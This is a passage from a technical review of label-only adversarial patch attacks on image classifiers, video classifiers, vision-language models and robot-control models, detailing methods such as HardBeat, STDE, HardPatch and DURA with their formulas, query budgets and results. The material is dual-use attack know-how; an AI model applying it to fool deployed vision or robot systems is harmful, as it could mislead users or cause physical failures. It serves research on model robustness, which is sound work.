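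*IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) searches jointly over the shape, position, number and content of several patches. It first uses differential evolution to choose the masks and their content, then refines the content with a second evolutionary search. A separate step merges neighbouring regions into connected, irregular patches that someone could apply to an object. According to the abstract, IMPACT significantly outperforms several leading attacks.

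The abstract doesn't make clear whether IMPACT needs confidence scores. It describes the search as "gradient-free", a term that covers both attacks that use scores and attacks that use only labels. The second phase makes scores more likely, because it changes the content of patches whose shape is already fixed. With labels alone, the attack couldn't detect the effect of most such changes unless it averaged over many views or images. IMPACT shouldn't count as a label-only attack without evidence that it works from the top label alone.

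### Which label-only patch attack came first

Chen and colleagues present DevoPatch (2023) as the first exploration of label-only patch attacks. GRAPHITE, which Feng and colleagues posted in 2020 and revised in 2022, also uses only the top label. It can replace the pixels inside a mask with any colours and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, which matches the formula Chen and colleagues use for a patch.

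The claim therefore holds only if a patch must be one solid block. GRAPHITE's cuts can leave several separate pieces with ragged outlines, while DevoPatch always produces a single rectangle. Feng and colleagues use the word "patch" both ways, calling their own low-query results "small-patch attacks" but elsewhere describing patch attacks as a similar kind of attack limited to a single patch.

Other researchers don't require a patch to be a single block. PatchAttack, the score-based attack from 2020, places up to ten separate squares, and its makers still named it a patch attack. By that usage, GRAPHITE was the first label-only patch attack, and DevoPatch was the first to confine the change to one rectangle. The distinction matters in practice because some defences assume a single compact patch.

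SparseEvo also came before DevoPatch, but the pixels it changes are scattered and don't form a patch in the ordinary sense. DevoPatch's search procedure is closer to SparseEvo's than to GRAPHITE's, since it handles candidates in nearly the same way as SparseEvo. The main change in DevoPatch is that it describes the mask with two corner points instead of 50,176 separate choices. As a result, it can't reach SparseEvo's very small pixel counts, but the patch is always connected and the search can finish in about a thousand queries.

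## One patch for many images

DevoPatch and GRAPHITE make a new patch for every victim image. With a universal patch, the attacker queries the model only while designing the patch and can then apply it to new images without further queries. A universal patch is much harder to make because it has to work wherever the banana is in the photograph and whatever surrounds it, while DevoPatch can fit its window to a single photograph. Brown and colleagues, who had access to gradients, found that a reliable universal targeted patch had to be significantly larger than a patch that only had to get one image misclassified.

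With labels only, the attacker also loses the safe starting point. They could cover 100 banana photographs with a complete toaster picture, get "toaster" every time, and start shrinking it, but the photographs would lose that label at different patch sizes. Keeping the label on all 100 would require a patch large enough for the most resistant photograph, so a small universal patch has to fail on some images.

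### The share of images that flip

These failures give the attacker a graded signal. Suppose a draft patch makes the model return "toaster" for 12 of the 100 photographs, and a small change to its colours raises the count to 15. The label of a single photograph would probably have stayed the same, but among 100 photographs some are usually close to changing, so a small improvement can raise the count. GRAPHITE gets a similar signal by counting the views of one sign on which the attack succeeds.

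*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) describes two attacks that add a faint computer-generated texture to the whole image. The universal version uses only labels, because the share of images fooled is enough to guide the search. The version for single images uses scores, because a yes-or-no answer would give the search "minimal usable information".

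If a patch flips no photograph's label, small changes to the patch usually leave the count at zero, so the attacker still can't tell which changes help.

### Universal changes to the whole image

Label-only universal attacks began with faint changes to the whole image. Hogan and Kailkhura (2018), in *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations*, extended the distance g(θ) that Cheng and colleagues had defined for one image. For a direction θ, they measure how far all the images have to move before the model mislabels a share p of them:

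h(θ, p) = the smallest λ > 0 for which at least a share p of the images change label when λ·θ/‖θ‖ is added

They first tried to minimise the distance at which every image changes label, but found this difficult, probably because that distance depends only on the image that is hardest to fool. A change of direction that helps all the other images can leave it unchanged. They replaced it with two easier targets: the distance at which a chosen proportion of the images change label, and a single number that combines the separate distances for all the images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the second target produced a faint change that fooled a small network on most of 1,000 images. They give no query counts, and the network was only 82.5% accurate before the attack.

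The texture attack from the same year has only four settings to adjust. After a search on 50 ImageNet photographs, its best pattern made the classifier Inception v3 wrong on 71.4% of 5,000 other photographs. The search accounts for only part of this result, since half of all randomly drawn patterns of this kind exceeded 57%. Both figures include the 22.3% of photographs that the model got wrong without any added texture.

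In *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) build up a striped pattern. At each step they test adding some diagonal stripes to the pattern and subtracting the same stripes, and keep whichever version fools more images. A pattern built using 500 images fooled the ImageNet classifier VGG16 on 77.4% of 10,000 new images, compared with 57.8% for a gradient-based method with changes of about the same size. But 1,000 steps, each testing two versions on 500 images, would take a million queries.

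They also attacked a digit-recognition model hosted on Microsoft's Azure service. The attack succeeded 83% of the time when any wrong digit counted and 40% of the time when the model had to predict a particular wrong digit. The usual gap between untargeted and targeted attacks therefore applies to universal changes too.

### HardBeat: choosing a place and first colours

Tao, An and colleagues (2023) present HardBeat in *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack* and describe it as the first label-only attack to make universal patches. Each patch has to make the model label images of one class as one other class, such as frogs as birds, so it is universal only across images of the first class.

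HardBeat first searches for a good position. A 7 × 7 square can go in 676 places on a 32 × 32 image. HardBeat draws places at random, fills the square with random colours each time, and records the share of images that flip. For the last 30% of the draws, it tries only places within about two pixels of the best one so far, because a patch that works in one place often works nearby. It then fixes the position and tries random changes to the colours, keeping those that help.

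HardBeat makes its random colours extreme by drawing each red, green or blue value between −4 and 4 and then clipping it to the permitted range from 0 to 1. Half of the values become 0, three eighths become 1, and one eighth fall in between. In tests on CIFAR-10, such patches tended to have higher initial success rates than patches with evenly spread colours. Tao and colleagues suggest that models are less sensitive to the moderate colours common in ordinary pictures.

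### Returning to good patches and mixing them

After this start, HardBeat improves the colours in repeated steps. At each step, it first decides which patch to work on:

1. It picks one of the four best patches found so far, favouring those with higher success rates.
2. If the pick is at least as good as the current patch, it switches to the pick. If the pick is worse, it switches with a probability equal to the ratio of their success rates.
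3. In about half of the steps, it then mixes the chosen patch with a similar one.

If the current patch isn't among the best four, every patch HardBeat could pick is at least as good, so it always abandons the current one. A bad step therefore can't misdirect the search for long.

To find a partner for mixing, HardBeat multiplies each earlier patch's success rate by its similarity to the chosen patch, on a scale from 0 to 1. A patch with a similarity of 0.9 and a success rate of 40% gets 0.36, which beats one with a similarity of 0.6 and a success rate of 55%, at 0.33. The mixture is

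new patch = a·(chosen patch) + (1 − a)·(partner)

where a is a random number between 0 and 1. If a is 0.3 and a pixel's red value is 1.0 in the chosen patch and 0.2 in the partner, the mixture has 0.44. The idea is that two similar patches that both work fairly well may lie on either side of a better one.

### Estimating a direction from many images

HardBeat then estimates how to change the colours. For each image i, it makes b copies of the patch with small random noises η₁ to η_b, pastes them onto the image and queries the model. The answer y_ij is +1 if copy j gets the target label and −1 if it doesn't, and w_i is the average answer for that image. The image's own direction is

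g_i = (1/b) · Σ (y_ij − w_i) · η_j

If one of four copies succeeds, w_i is −0.5. The successful noise is then multiplied by 1.5 and each of the others by −0.5, so g_i points towards the noise that worked. If all the copies succeed or all fail, y_ij − w_i is zero for every copy, and HardBeat uses w_i times the average noise instead. This points towards the average noise if the copies succeeded and away from it if they failed.

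HopSkipJump also averages noises according to the label, but it was designed for one image. With many images, the separate directions often point in opposite ways and cancel out. HardBeat therefore scales each direction to length one and gives it a weight s_i:

d = (1/n) · Σ s_i · g_i / ‖g_i‖

Here n is the number of images. A standard optimiser called Adam uses d to update the patch. The weight depends on c_i, the change in the image's average answer w_i since the previous step:

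- If c_i is positive, s_i = e^(c_i). HardBeat divides this by 5 if all the copies now get the target label.
- If c_i is zero or negative, s_i = ln(c_i + 3).

Four images might get these weights:

| What happened to the image | Average answer, before and after | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| More copies succeed than before | −0.6 → 0.2 | e^0.8 = 2.23 |
| All copies now succeed | 0.8 → 1 | e^0.2 / 5 = 0.24 |
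| All copies still fail | −1 → −1 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| Fewer copies succeed than before | 0.4 → −0.2 | ln 2.4 = 0.88 |

The exponential gives the most influence to images where the patch is making progress, up to a weight of 7.4, while the logarithm gives less to images where it is becoming less effective. The average answer can't fall by more than 2, so adding 3 keeps the logarithm from becoming negative. Dividing by 5 is meant to stop images on which the patch already fools the model from dominating the direction.

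The printed rules don't quite achieve this last aim. They apply the division only when the average has just risen to 1. If all of an image's copies also succeeded in the previous step, the change is zero, so the image gets a weight of 1.10, the same as an image that never flips. This may not matter much in practice. When Tao and colleagues removed the division, 26 pairs of classes exceeded 50% success instead of 25.

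### The test and its results

Tao and colleagues tested HardBeat on four image datasets, with two models for each. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain animals and vehicles, SVHN contains digits from house numbers, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs. The patch was a 7 × 7 pixel square covering 4.79% of a 32 × 32 image. Each attack could use 100 images of the victim class and 50,000 queries, except on the traffic signs, where it could use 50 images and 25,000 queries.

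The table shows the number of class pairs for which the patch exceeded a given success rate. Tao and colleagues adapted HopSkipJump to change only the colours inside a patch, and it was the strongest competing label-only attack overall.

| Images and model | Pairs | Above 90%: HardBeat | Above 90%: HopSkipJump | Above 50%: HardBeat | Above 50%: HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 90 | 7 | 0 | 25 | 7 |
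| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 90 | 12 | 0 | 26 | 9 |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 90 | 4 | 0 | 34 | 9 |
| SVHN, ResNet34 | 90 | 3 | 0 | 33 | 12 |
| STL-10, GoogleNet | 90 | 12 | 4 | 35 | 12 |
| STL-10, DenseNet121 | 90 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 6 |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 1,806 | 70 | 28 | 293 | 103 |
| GTSRB, ResNet50 | 1,806 | 156 | 74 | 428 | 157 |

HardBeat is clearly better than its rivals, but it fails on most pairs. On the six models with ten classes, 68% of its patches worked on at most half of the images, and only 8% worked on more than 90%. Tao and colleagues set a minimum goal of a success rate above one divided by the number of classes, which is 10% for CIFAR-10. On ResNet18, 30 of the 90 pairs did not meet even that goal.

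They reply that each working patch is like a separate vulnerability in software, and an attacker needs only one. That is fair if the attacker doesn't care which classes are involved. An attacker who needs the model to mistake one particular class for another has perhaps a one-in-three chance of finding a patch that works on most images.

Success also depends heavily on the target class. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, most of the patches that worked made the model predict "car", "bird" or "cat". Tao and colleagues suspect that the model recognises these classes partly by simple features, such as a few pixel colours, which a small patch can imitate.

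The success rates may be slightly too high, because the patches may have been tested on some of the same images used to make them. Tao and colleagues used fewer images for the traffic-sign attacks because some classes have fewer than 100 test images, which suggests that the images came from the test set. These images would make up only a tenth of the test images for a class on CIFAR-10, but could make up more than half for the rarest traffic signs.

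### Patch size, number of images and the parts of the method

Patch size strongly affects success. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a 3 × 3 patch exceeded 50% success for 5 pairs, a 5 × 5 patch for 13 and the 7 × 7 patch for 25. Shape matters less, since a 3 × 16 strip also reached 25 pairs and two separate 5 × 5 squares reached 24.

More images also help HardBeat, even though each test of a patch then takes more queries. A budget of 50,000 queries allows 5,000 complete tests of a patch with 10 images, but only 500 with 100. HardBeat exceeded 50% for 12 pairs with 10 images, 22 with 50 and 25 with 100. HopSkipJump barely improved, with 6, 9 and 7 pairs. This fits the claim that plain averaging can't reconcile the directions from many images.

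Removing parts of HardBeat gives more direct evidence:

| Version | Pairs above 90% | Pairs above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Full HardBeat | 7 | 25 |
| Without returning to earlier patches | 7 | 20 |
| Without mixing patches | 3 | 14 |
| Without weighting the images | 2 | 9 |

The weights seem to matter most. For turning cats into dogs, they raised the success rate from 20.9% to 80.1%. The benefit of returning to earlier patches is less certain, because a drop from 25 to 20 pairs above 50% could be chance. When Tao and colleagues raised the share of fully random places in the opening search from 70% to 80%, the number of pairs above 50% fell from 25 to 17. Such a small adjustment shouldn't matter that much, so either the method is sensitive to small changes or results vary a lot from run to run. They report no repeated runs.

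### Why copied pixels do badly here

GRAPHITE and SparseEvo take their pixels from an image of the target class, which works well when there is one victim image. Tao and colleagues gave both methods the same set of victim images and one target-class image. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, with the patches cut down to 49 pixels, GRAPHITE exceeded 50% success for one pair and SparseEvo for none.

Trimming a finished patch might be unfair to these attacks, so Tao and colleagues also tested the patches at full size. GRAPHITE's patches covered 170 pixels on average, about 17% of the image, and their success rate exceeded 50% for 6 pairs, compared with 25 pairs for HardBeat's much smaller squares. SparseEvo's patches covered 95 pixels on average and did not exceed 50% for any pair. GRAPHITE also used about 128,000 queries per pair, more than twice HardBeat's budget.

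A copied fragment can succeed on one image because the search fits it to that image. It may cover the right part of one banana, or add just enough of a toaster to change a close decision. In the next photograph, the banana is somewhere else and the decision is less close, so the same fragment may fail. SparseEvo's results are consistent with this: it exceeded 10% success for 33 pairs with 10 victim images, but for only 14 pairs with 100.

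Copied pixels work better when all the pictures have a similar layout. A traffic sign usually fills the middle of its picture, so a fragment copied from one sign lands on a matching part of another. On ResNet50, SparseEvo's full-size patches exceeded 50% for 31 of 200 traffic-sign pairs, compared with 17 for HopSkipJump's smaller squares and 49 for HardBeat's.

On the pairs where HardBeat had near-zero success, none of the random noises made any image flip, so the attack had no signal to follow. Tao and colleagues also tried guiding it with a target-class image on these pairs, but this didn't help much. They give no figures for this test. They add that an attack with full access to the model also had limited success on the same pairs, so some pairs may be hard for any patch this small, however much access the attacker has.

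So the usual advice to start from an image of the target class applies to attacks on one image. For a universal patch, starting from random extreme colours works better, although the success rate is low at first. The evidence comes from small images, though, and Tao and colleagues didn't include DevoPatch in their comparison.

### Models trained on Azure and Clarifai

Tao and colleagues also attacked two models hosted by commercial services, Microsoft Azure and Clarifai. They uploaded the house-number digits to each service, had it train a classifier, and queried the classifier through the service's ordinary interface. Nobody else used these models, so the attack was not tested on a product in real use.

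Each attack could use only 10 images and 240 queries. Over ten pairs of digits on each service, HardBeat's success rate on 100 test images averaged 74% on both Azure and Clarifai, compared with 60% on Azure and 53% on Clarifai for HopSkipJump. HardBeat did better on every pair on both services.

Because the budget is so small, it matters what counts as one query. The paper never defines the term, but describes an attacker who can "obtain the predicted label for each query", which implies one image per query. The results of a defence test fit this reading, since the defence flagged 0.4% of the queries in some attacks and 1.3% in another, which correspond to one and three queries out of 240. Microsoft's *Call the Prediction API* also describes a call that submits and scores a single image.

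If so, 240 queries are enough to test a patch on all ten images only 24 times, including the opening search. A success rate of 74% after so little searching suggests that these pairs were easy. On Tao and colleagues' own digit models, only about a third of all pairs exceeded 50% after 50,000 queries, yet all twenty pairs on the commercial services did. Tao and colleagues don't explain how they chose the pairs, and every pair on Clarifai had 3 or 4 as its target. The 74% average is therefore a poor guide to the success rate for a randomly chosen pair.

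The services probably also returned confidence scores, which the attack ignored. According to Clarifai's *API Outputs*, its image-recognition service returns a confidence value with each label. Tao and colleagues don't name the Azure product they used, but Azure's service for custom image classifiers returns a probability with every label, according to Microsoft's *Custom Vision Prediction 3.0*. The test shows that labels were enough to attack these models, though a real attacker would have had no reason to ignore the scores.

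### Work since HardBeat

HardBeat has no obvious successor among newer attacks on image classifiers. Recent label-only research has concentrated on single images. Yuan and colleagues, for example, use GuidedRay to attack one image at a time and count the queries for each image separately.

Newer patch attacks often rely on the model's confidence scores. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) needs these scores to attack object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. It makes a separate patch for each image and enlarges it when progress stalls. The patches removed the detector's top class on 77.5% of images, with a median of 49 queries and a patch area of 8.3%.

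*BB-Patch* (2024) is more closely related, since it makes patches without access to a model's internals and compares them with a universal patch made using gradients. On pictures of distracted drivers, its patch reduced a ResNet50's accuracy from 97.6% to 51.2%, while the gradient-based patch reduced it only to 65.7%. But the attack may use scores, so this result doesn't show how well an attack would work using only labels.

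HardBeat has not been tested on larger images, and whether it works on them is the main open question. Its 7 × 7 patch has 147 colour values to set. A patch covering the same share of a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph would be 49 pixels wide and have 7,203. With so many values, random noise gives a much poorer estimate of the best direction in which to change them, so the attack would probably need more queries or a patch made of larger blocks of colour.

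## Label-only patches on video and on models that answer in text

DevoPatch, GRAPHITE and HardBeat attack models that take one picture and return one class name. A video classifier takes a sequence of frames, so the attacker also has to choose which frames to alter. A vision-language model takes one picture but answers in text, and the attacker can learn more from a sentence than from a class name.

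### Windows in selected frames

In *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) attack classifiers that name the action in a short clip. Their method, STDE, closely resembles DevoPatch. To get a clip of surfing labelled "billiards", it takes a clip the model already labels "billiards", cuts rectangles out of some of its frames, and pastes each one into the same position in the same frame of the surfing clip, without altering the colours.

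For a clip of 16 frames, a candidate consists of 64 whole numbers, four for each frame's rectangle, and 16 ones and zeros that mark which frames get a patch. Jiang and colleagues call the marked frames key frames. STDE ranks candidates by DevoPatch's fitness rule, where lower is better, but subtracts an extra term for those that get the target class:

fitness = number of changed pixels − λ·I

I is the area where the rectangles in different key frames overlap, and λ is 1. Jiang and colleagues reward this overlap because they expect patches that line up from frame to frame to convey more about an action than scattered ones, so STDE doesn't always prefer the smallest patch. Two 40 × 40 windows in the same place in two frames change 3,200 pixels and overlap by 1,600, so their fitness is 1,600. Two 30 × 30 windows that don't overlap change only 1,800 pixels, but their fitness is worse, at 1,800.

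STDE keeps 15 candidates and moves the rectangles by differential evolution, as DevoPatch does. It also needs a rule for the frames. It takes the best candidate's key frames, keeps those that at least one of two other candidates shares, and then flips one or two frames at random. Here is one step for a clip of six frames:

| | Frames |
|---|---|
| Best candidate | 1 1 0 1 1 0 |
| First of two others | 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
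| Second of two others | 0 0 1 1 0 1 |
| Frames of the best that another shares | 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| After one random flip | 1 0 0 1 0 1 |

The sharing rule can only remove frames, which pushes the search towards fewer patches. The random flip can bring a frame back.

### Results on three video classifiers

Jiang and colleagues tested STDE on three classifiers, C3D, Non-local and TPN, and two collections of clips. UCF-101 covers 101 kinds of action and Kinetics-400 covers 400. They drew one clip from each class and used only clips that the model classified correctly. Every attack succeeded, which again follows from the design, so the area and the queries are what matter:

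| Model and clips | Untargeted area | Untargeted queries | Targeted area | Targeted queries | Targeted area without the frame search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 4.06% | 2,600 | 18.70% | 2,700 | 24.90% |
| Non-local, UCF-101 | 0.70% | 2,620 | 9.33% | 2,820 | 12.00% |
| TPN, UCF-101 | 3.64% | 2,730 | 9.41% | 2,850 | 10.90% |
| C3D, Kinetics-400 | 2.06% | 1,800 | 26.10% | 8,310 | 36.30% |
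| Non-local, Kinetics-400 | 1.03% | 2,783 | 7.02% | 3,751 | 18.40% |
| TPN, Kinetics-400 | 6.14% | 2,798 | 20.00% | 3,677 | 22.10% |

These areas are shares of the whole clip, including frames without a patch, so they understate how large the patches look in the frames that have them. If half the frames had a patch, an area of 18.70% would mean that the rectangles covered 37% of each of those frames. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing*, object that STDE's patches are large enough to affect viewers' understanding of the video.

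Jiang and colleagues also compared STDE with attacks designed to use scores, but gave those attacks only labels. The patch version of Sparse-RS succeeded in 4% of targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, although its patches covered 25% of the clip. When Tang and colleagues ran Sparse-RS with scores on the same kind of model and clips, it succeeded in 57% of targeted attacks with patches covering about 5% of the clip, though with a higher query limit. So STDE's large lead mostly shows that attacks designed to use scores fail without them.

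### Which parts of STDE matter

Searching over frames reduced the average patch area across the six tests from 20.8% to 15.1% for targeted attacks and from 3.3% to 2.9% for untargeted attacks. The largest gain was on Non-local with Kinetics-400, the only test with clips of 32 frames instead of 16. This may be because a longer clip has more frames that the attack can leave unchanged.

The small random changes to the candidates matter more than how patch size is measured. When Jiang and colleagues removed these changes, the search settled too early, and the targeted patches grew by about 20 percentage points. Counting changed pixels instead of measuring colour differences shrank the patches by only about 1 point in targeted attacks and 0.16 in untargeted ones.

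They also replaced the second clip with random noise or blocks of plain colour. Targeted attacks then couldn't start, because no candidate produced the target class. Untargeted patches on C3D grew by about 5 points, roughly doubling in size. Using plain colours weakened DevoPatch much less on still images. Covering an object may work less well on video because the object stays visible in the frames without a patch.

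The shape of the patch matters too. Jiang and colleagues tried a version of STDE that imitates the viewer comments that scroll across the picture on some video sites. White lettering changed C3D's prediction on 65.3% of clips but produced the target class on only 17.8%. Filling the letters with the target-class clip raised the targeted rate to 23.8%, presumably because the letters show too little of the clip to raise it further.

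STDE suits edited video files better than real scenes because its patch appears in some frames and not others, which a sticker on an object can't do. It also fits the patch to the exact frames the model receives. If a video service samples its own frames, part of the patch could be lost unless the attacker knows which frames it will pick.

### HardPatch and answers in sentences

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in text. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, which the journal *Pattern Recognition* published online in June 2026, presents an attack on such models called HardPatch. It never sees the model's confidence and works only from the text:

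1. **Find the sensitive places.** Divide the picture into 49 equal tiles. Black out one tile at a time and compare the new answer with the original one.
2. **Insert noise.** Replace the most sensitive tile with random noise.
3. **Adjust the noise.** Try many small random changes and move in the average direction of those that help.
4. **Add another tile.** If the answer still isn't close enough to the wanted one, repeat with the next most sensitive tile, up to four in total.

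To compare two answers, HardPatch uses CLIP, a public model that converts text into a list of numbers. Sim is the similarity between two such lists, from 0 to 1. The first step gives each tile m a score:

importance of tile m = 1 − Sim(answer with tile m blacked out, original answer)

If blacking out the tile with the banana changes the answer enough to lower the similarity to 0.7, that tile scores 0.3. A tile showing part of the wall might score 0.02.

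For the third step, let δ be the current noise and Δ₁ to Δ_K the small random changes. HardPatch calculates

v = (1/K) · Σ φ_k · Δ_k
new δ = δ + v/‖v‖

In a targeted attack, φ_k is 1 if change k brings the answer closer to the target text, and 0 otherwise. In an untargeted attack, φ_k is 1 if the change moves the answer further from the original. The attack stops when the similarity to the target text exceeds 0.8, or when the similarity to the original answer falls below 0.6.

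### How well HardPatch works

Ai, Chen and colleagues, who developed HardPatch, tested it on four open models: BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. The target text in the main test was "Unknown". Averaging over the four models and three kinds of question, on photographs from the MS-COCO collection, gives these similarities to the target text:

| Tiles replaced | Share of the picture | Similarity to the target text |
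|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.453 |
| The most sensitive | 2.0% | 0.655 |
| Up to two, most sensitive first | up to 4.1% | 0.745 |
| Up to three, most sensitive first | up to 6.1% | 0.814 |
| Up to four, most sensitive first | up to 8.2% | 0.845 |
| Up to four, in random order | up to 8.2% | 0.702 |

Choosing the tiles well matters, since two sensitive tiles do better than four random ones. The averages for three and four tiles are just above 0.8 partly because the attack stops at that value, and they don't show what share of the attacks succeeded.

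HardPatch also reached similarities of 0.78 to 0.85 with the target "Bomb", which is a harder test than "Unknown" because a model might say something like "Unknown" about any damaged picture. Blacking out tiles without adding noise left the similarity to the target at 0.46 to 0.48 and the similarity to the original answer above 0.9. HardPatch therefore doesn't work mainly by hiding parts of the picture, whereas DevoPatch's untargeted attacks seem to.

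In the paper's main comparison, HardPatch scored 0.81 for "attack success" with 150 queries, while noise over the whole picture scored 0.69 with 300. The paper doesn't define "attack success", which could be the share of successful attacks or the average similarity that it reports elsewhere.

The reported total of 150 queries is harder to accept because it conflicts with the paper's stated settings. Testing the 49 tiles leaves about 100 queries, but the settings try 200 random changes in every adjustment step and allow 100 steps per tile. A single step would exceed the total, and one tile could take 20,000 queries. The paper's timings don't resolve this conflict, since 2.4 minutes per attack at 0.1 seconds per answer would allow about 1,400 queries. Noise in a few well-chosen tiles may still work better than noise everywhere, but 150 is not a reliable estimate of how many queries the attack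 needs.

It is also unclear how visible the patches are. For most experiments, Ai and colleagues limit changes to 16 steps on the 0 to 255 colour scale. If they measure these changes from the original picture, HardPatch adds faint noise to the tiles instead of replacing them, so the result isn't a patch in the usual sense.

### What a sentence reveals

Ai and colleagues call their attack "hard-label" because the attacker sees no confidence scores. But the model answers in sentences, which can give the attacker much more information than a class name, so this isn't label-only access in the sense used so far.

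Suppose the attacker wants the model to describe a toaster. The model first answers "a banana on a wooden table". After a small change to the patch, it answers "a shiny object on a wooden table". The second answer is closer to a toaster, so the attacker keeps the change. A classifier might have returned "banana" both times, and the attacker couldn't have told that the change helped.

This explains why HardPatch can start from noise, while DevoPatch and STDE need material from the target class. HopSkipJump checks whether each altered image has the target label, which doesn't help when the image is far from the target class. HardPatch instead checks whether the answer has moved closer to the target, which can happen from the first step.

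The signal can still disappear, because a small change to one tile may leave the sentence unchanged. If none of the changes helps, v is zero and the update formula divides zero by zero. Some models also choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change even when the picture doesn't. A product that lets users ask for a description gives the attacker a graded signal, but one that answers only "match" or "mismatch" gives a single bit, as an ordinary label-only system does.

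Text answers therefore give an attacker more information than labels but less than scores. HardPatch's results don't show that an attacker could build a patch from noise against a classifier that returns only class names.

Using text this way was not new. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, estimated a direction from the similarity between the model's answer and a target text:

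ĝ = (1/(N·σ)) · Σ [Sim(answer to x′ + σ·u_n, target) − Sim(answer to x′, target)] · u_n

Here x′ is the attacked image, each u_n is a random direction, σ is the step size and N is the number of directions, set to 100. This formula uses the size of each improvement, while HardPatch records only whether there was one.

Zhao and colleagues' attack made faint changes to the whole picture. They usually optimised an image on other, open models first, then used queries to improve it. On LLaVA, the first stage raised the average similarity to the target text only from 0.388 to 0.400, and the queries raised it to 0.542. They also tried queries alone on one model, UniDiffuser, but combining the two stages worked best. Ai and colleagues describe HardPatch as the first hard-label attack on vision-language models, but the claim holds only for patches.

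### The age of the tested models

HardPatch's four main test models all date from 2023. Ai and colleagues also tried four others, and the average similarities to the target text were 0.814 for Qwen2-VL, 0.798 for Intern-VL, 0.772 for Claude 3.5 and 0.759 for GPT-4V. An attack succeeds only above 0.8, so an average below that means at least some attacks failed. The results for the two commercial models, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4V, are the most relevant to real use, but both were several generations old by late 2026, so these tests don't show whether HardPatch works on current models.

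Researchers have attacked newer models mostly by transfer, which means optimising an image on open models and hoping that it also fools the closed one. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tests this on ten leading models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) also uses text answers from the victim, or from another closed model, to guide the attack, but the noise comes entirely from gradients on open models. When the other closed model guides the attack, the attacker sends the victim no queries while making the image. The attack spreads faint noise over the whole picture, so it isn't a patch attack.

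### Patches on robot-control models

Some robots run on a model that takes a camera picture and an instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and returns a movement. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, attack such models with a patch in the camera's view. Their method, DURA, has a version that sees only the returned movements. It tries to reduce

loss = average over frames of Σ w_i · (a_i − a*_i)²

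where a_i is one component of the movement, a*_i is the value the attacker wants, and w_i is a weight. Changes of position have a weight of 1, rotation 0.5 and the gripper 0.2. If the attacker wants the arm to stay still and a new patch shortens its movement from 5 centimetres to 4, the loss falls. A movement is thus an even more finely graded signal than a sentence.

DURA starts from an ordinary picture and alters it through an image generator, which keeps the patch looking natural. Each patch takes 100 updates of 2,048 queries each, or 204,800 queries in total. The number of model runs may be several times higher, because DURA tests each candidate on a batch of frames. But the attacker only has to run this search once, because the same patch can be used for many scenes and instructions.

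The robot model OpenVLA failed 86.0% of its simulated tasks with patches made from simulated scenes, and 79.3% with patches made using a version of the model trained on real-world data. The attack did not cause all of these failures, since OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch and 39.5% with the unaltered starting picture. An attack with the same access and budget that adjusted pixels directly reached only 42.3%, so a graded signal is not enough alone, and restricting the search to natural-looking pictures seems to help a great deal. A printed patch also froze a real robot arm, though Han and colleagues showed this on one task and may have used DURA's gradient version.

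In October 2026, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, managed without any queries to the robot model. Developers usually build these models by giving further training to a public vision-language model. Pang and colleagues used gradients on that public ancestor to make a patch that disrupts how it represents the scene, and then placed the patch in the robot's view. The patch covered 5% of the picture, at a random position. These are the shares of simulated tasks that the robots completed:

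| Robot model | No patch | Patch of random noise | Patch made on the ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 68.8% | 49.0% | 33.2% |
| UniVLA | 93.1% | 67.6% | 46.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 94.6% | 93.6% |

The patches clearly harmed the first two models but had almost no effect on π0.5. Pang and colleagues suggest that π0.5's further training changed its ancestor's internal representations too much, and that refining each movement in several steps smooths out disturbances.

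The attacker also has to pick the right ancestor model. OpenVLA still completed 43.8% of tasks when the patch was made on a partly related model. With a patch made on a more distant model, it completed 48.7%, about the same as with random noise. Pang and colleagues tested the patches only in simulation and on still photographs, so it isn't known whether a printed patch would work against a real robot.

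## What is lost when scores are withheld

Without the model's scores, an attacker seems mainly to need a larger patch. On ImageNet classifiers, label-only patches cover roughly 1.5 to 3 times as much of the image as patches made with scores, but they don't generally take more queries. In the whole-image attacks of Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, the size of the change was capped, so losing the scores mainly meant more queries.

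Papers that compare patch attacks directly seem to show a far greater loss, but much of it comes from how the researchers adapted the attacks and measured the results. In these comparisons, attacks designed to use scores often perform far worse when they get only labels.

### Patch attacks that use scores

Patch-RS, the patch version of Sparse-RS, starts with a square of random bright colours at a random position. In most steps it paints a smaller square inside the patch in a new colour, but every fifth or tenth step it tries a new position instead. It keeps a change only if the loss falls. In an untargeted attack, the loss is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so Patch-RS keeps a change that narrows this gap even if the predicted label stays the same.

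Croce and colleagues tested Patch-RS on 500 ImageNet images, with a single patch of fixed size for each image. They also ran LOAP, an attack that normally follows the model's gradients, in a version that estimates the gradients from scores. These are the success rates on ResNet-50:

| Attack | Access | Untargeted, 20 × 20 pixels | Targeted, 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOAP | Gradients | 82.2% | 94.8% |
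| Patch-RS | Scores | 79.5% | 55.6% |
| TPA, one patch | Scores | 49.0% | 6.0% |
| LOAP with estimated gradients | Scores | 40.6% | 18.4% |

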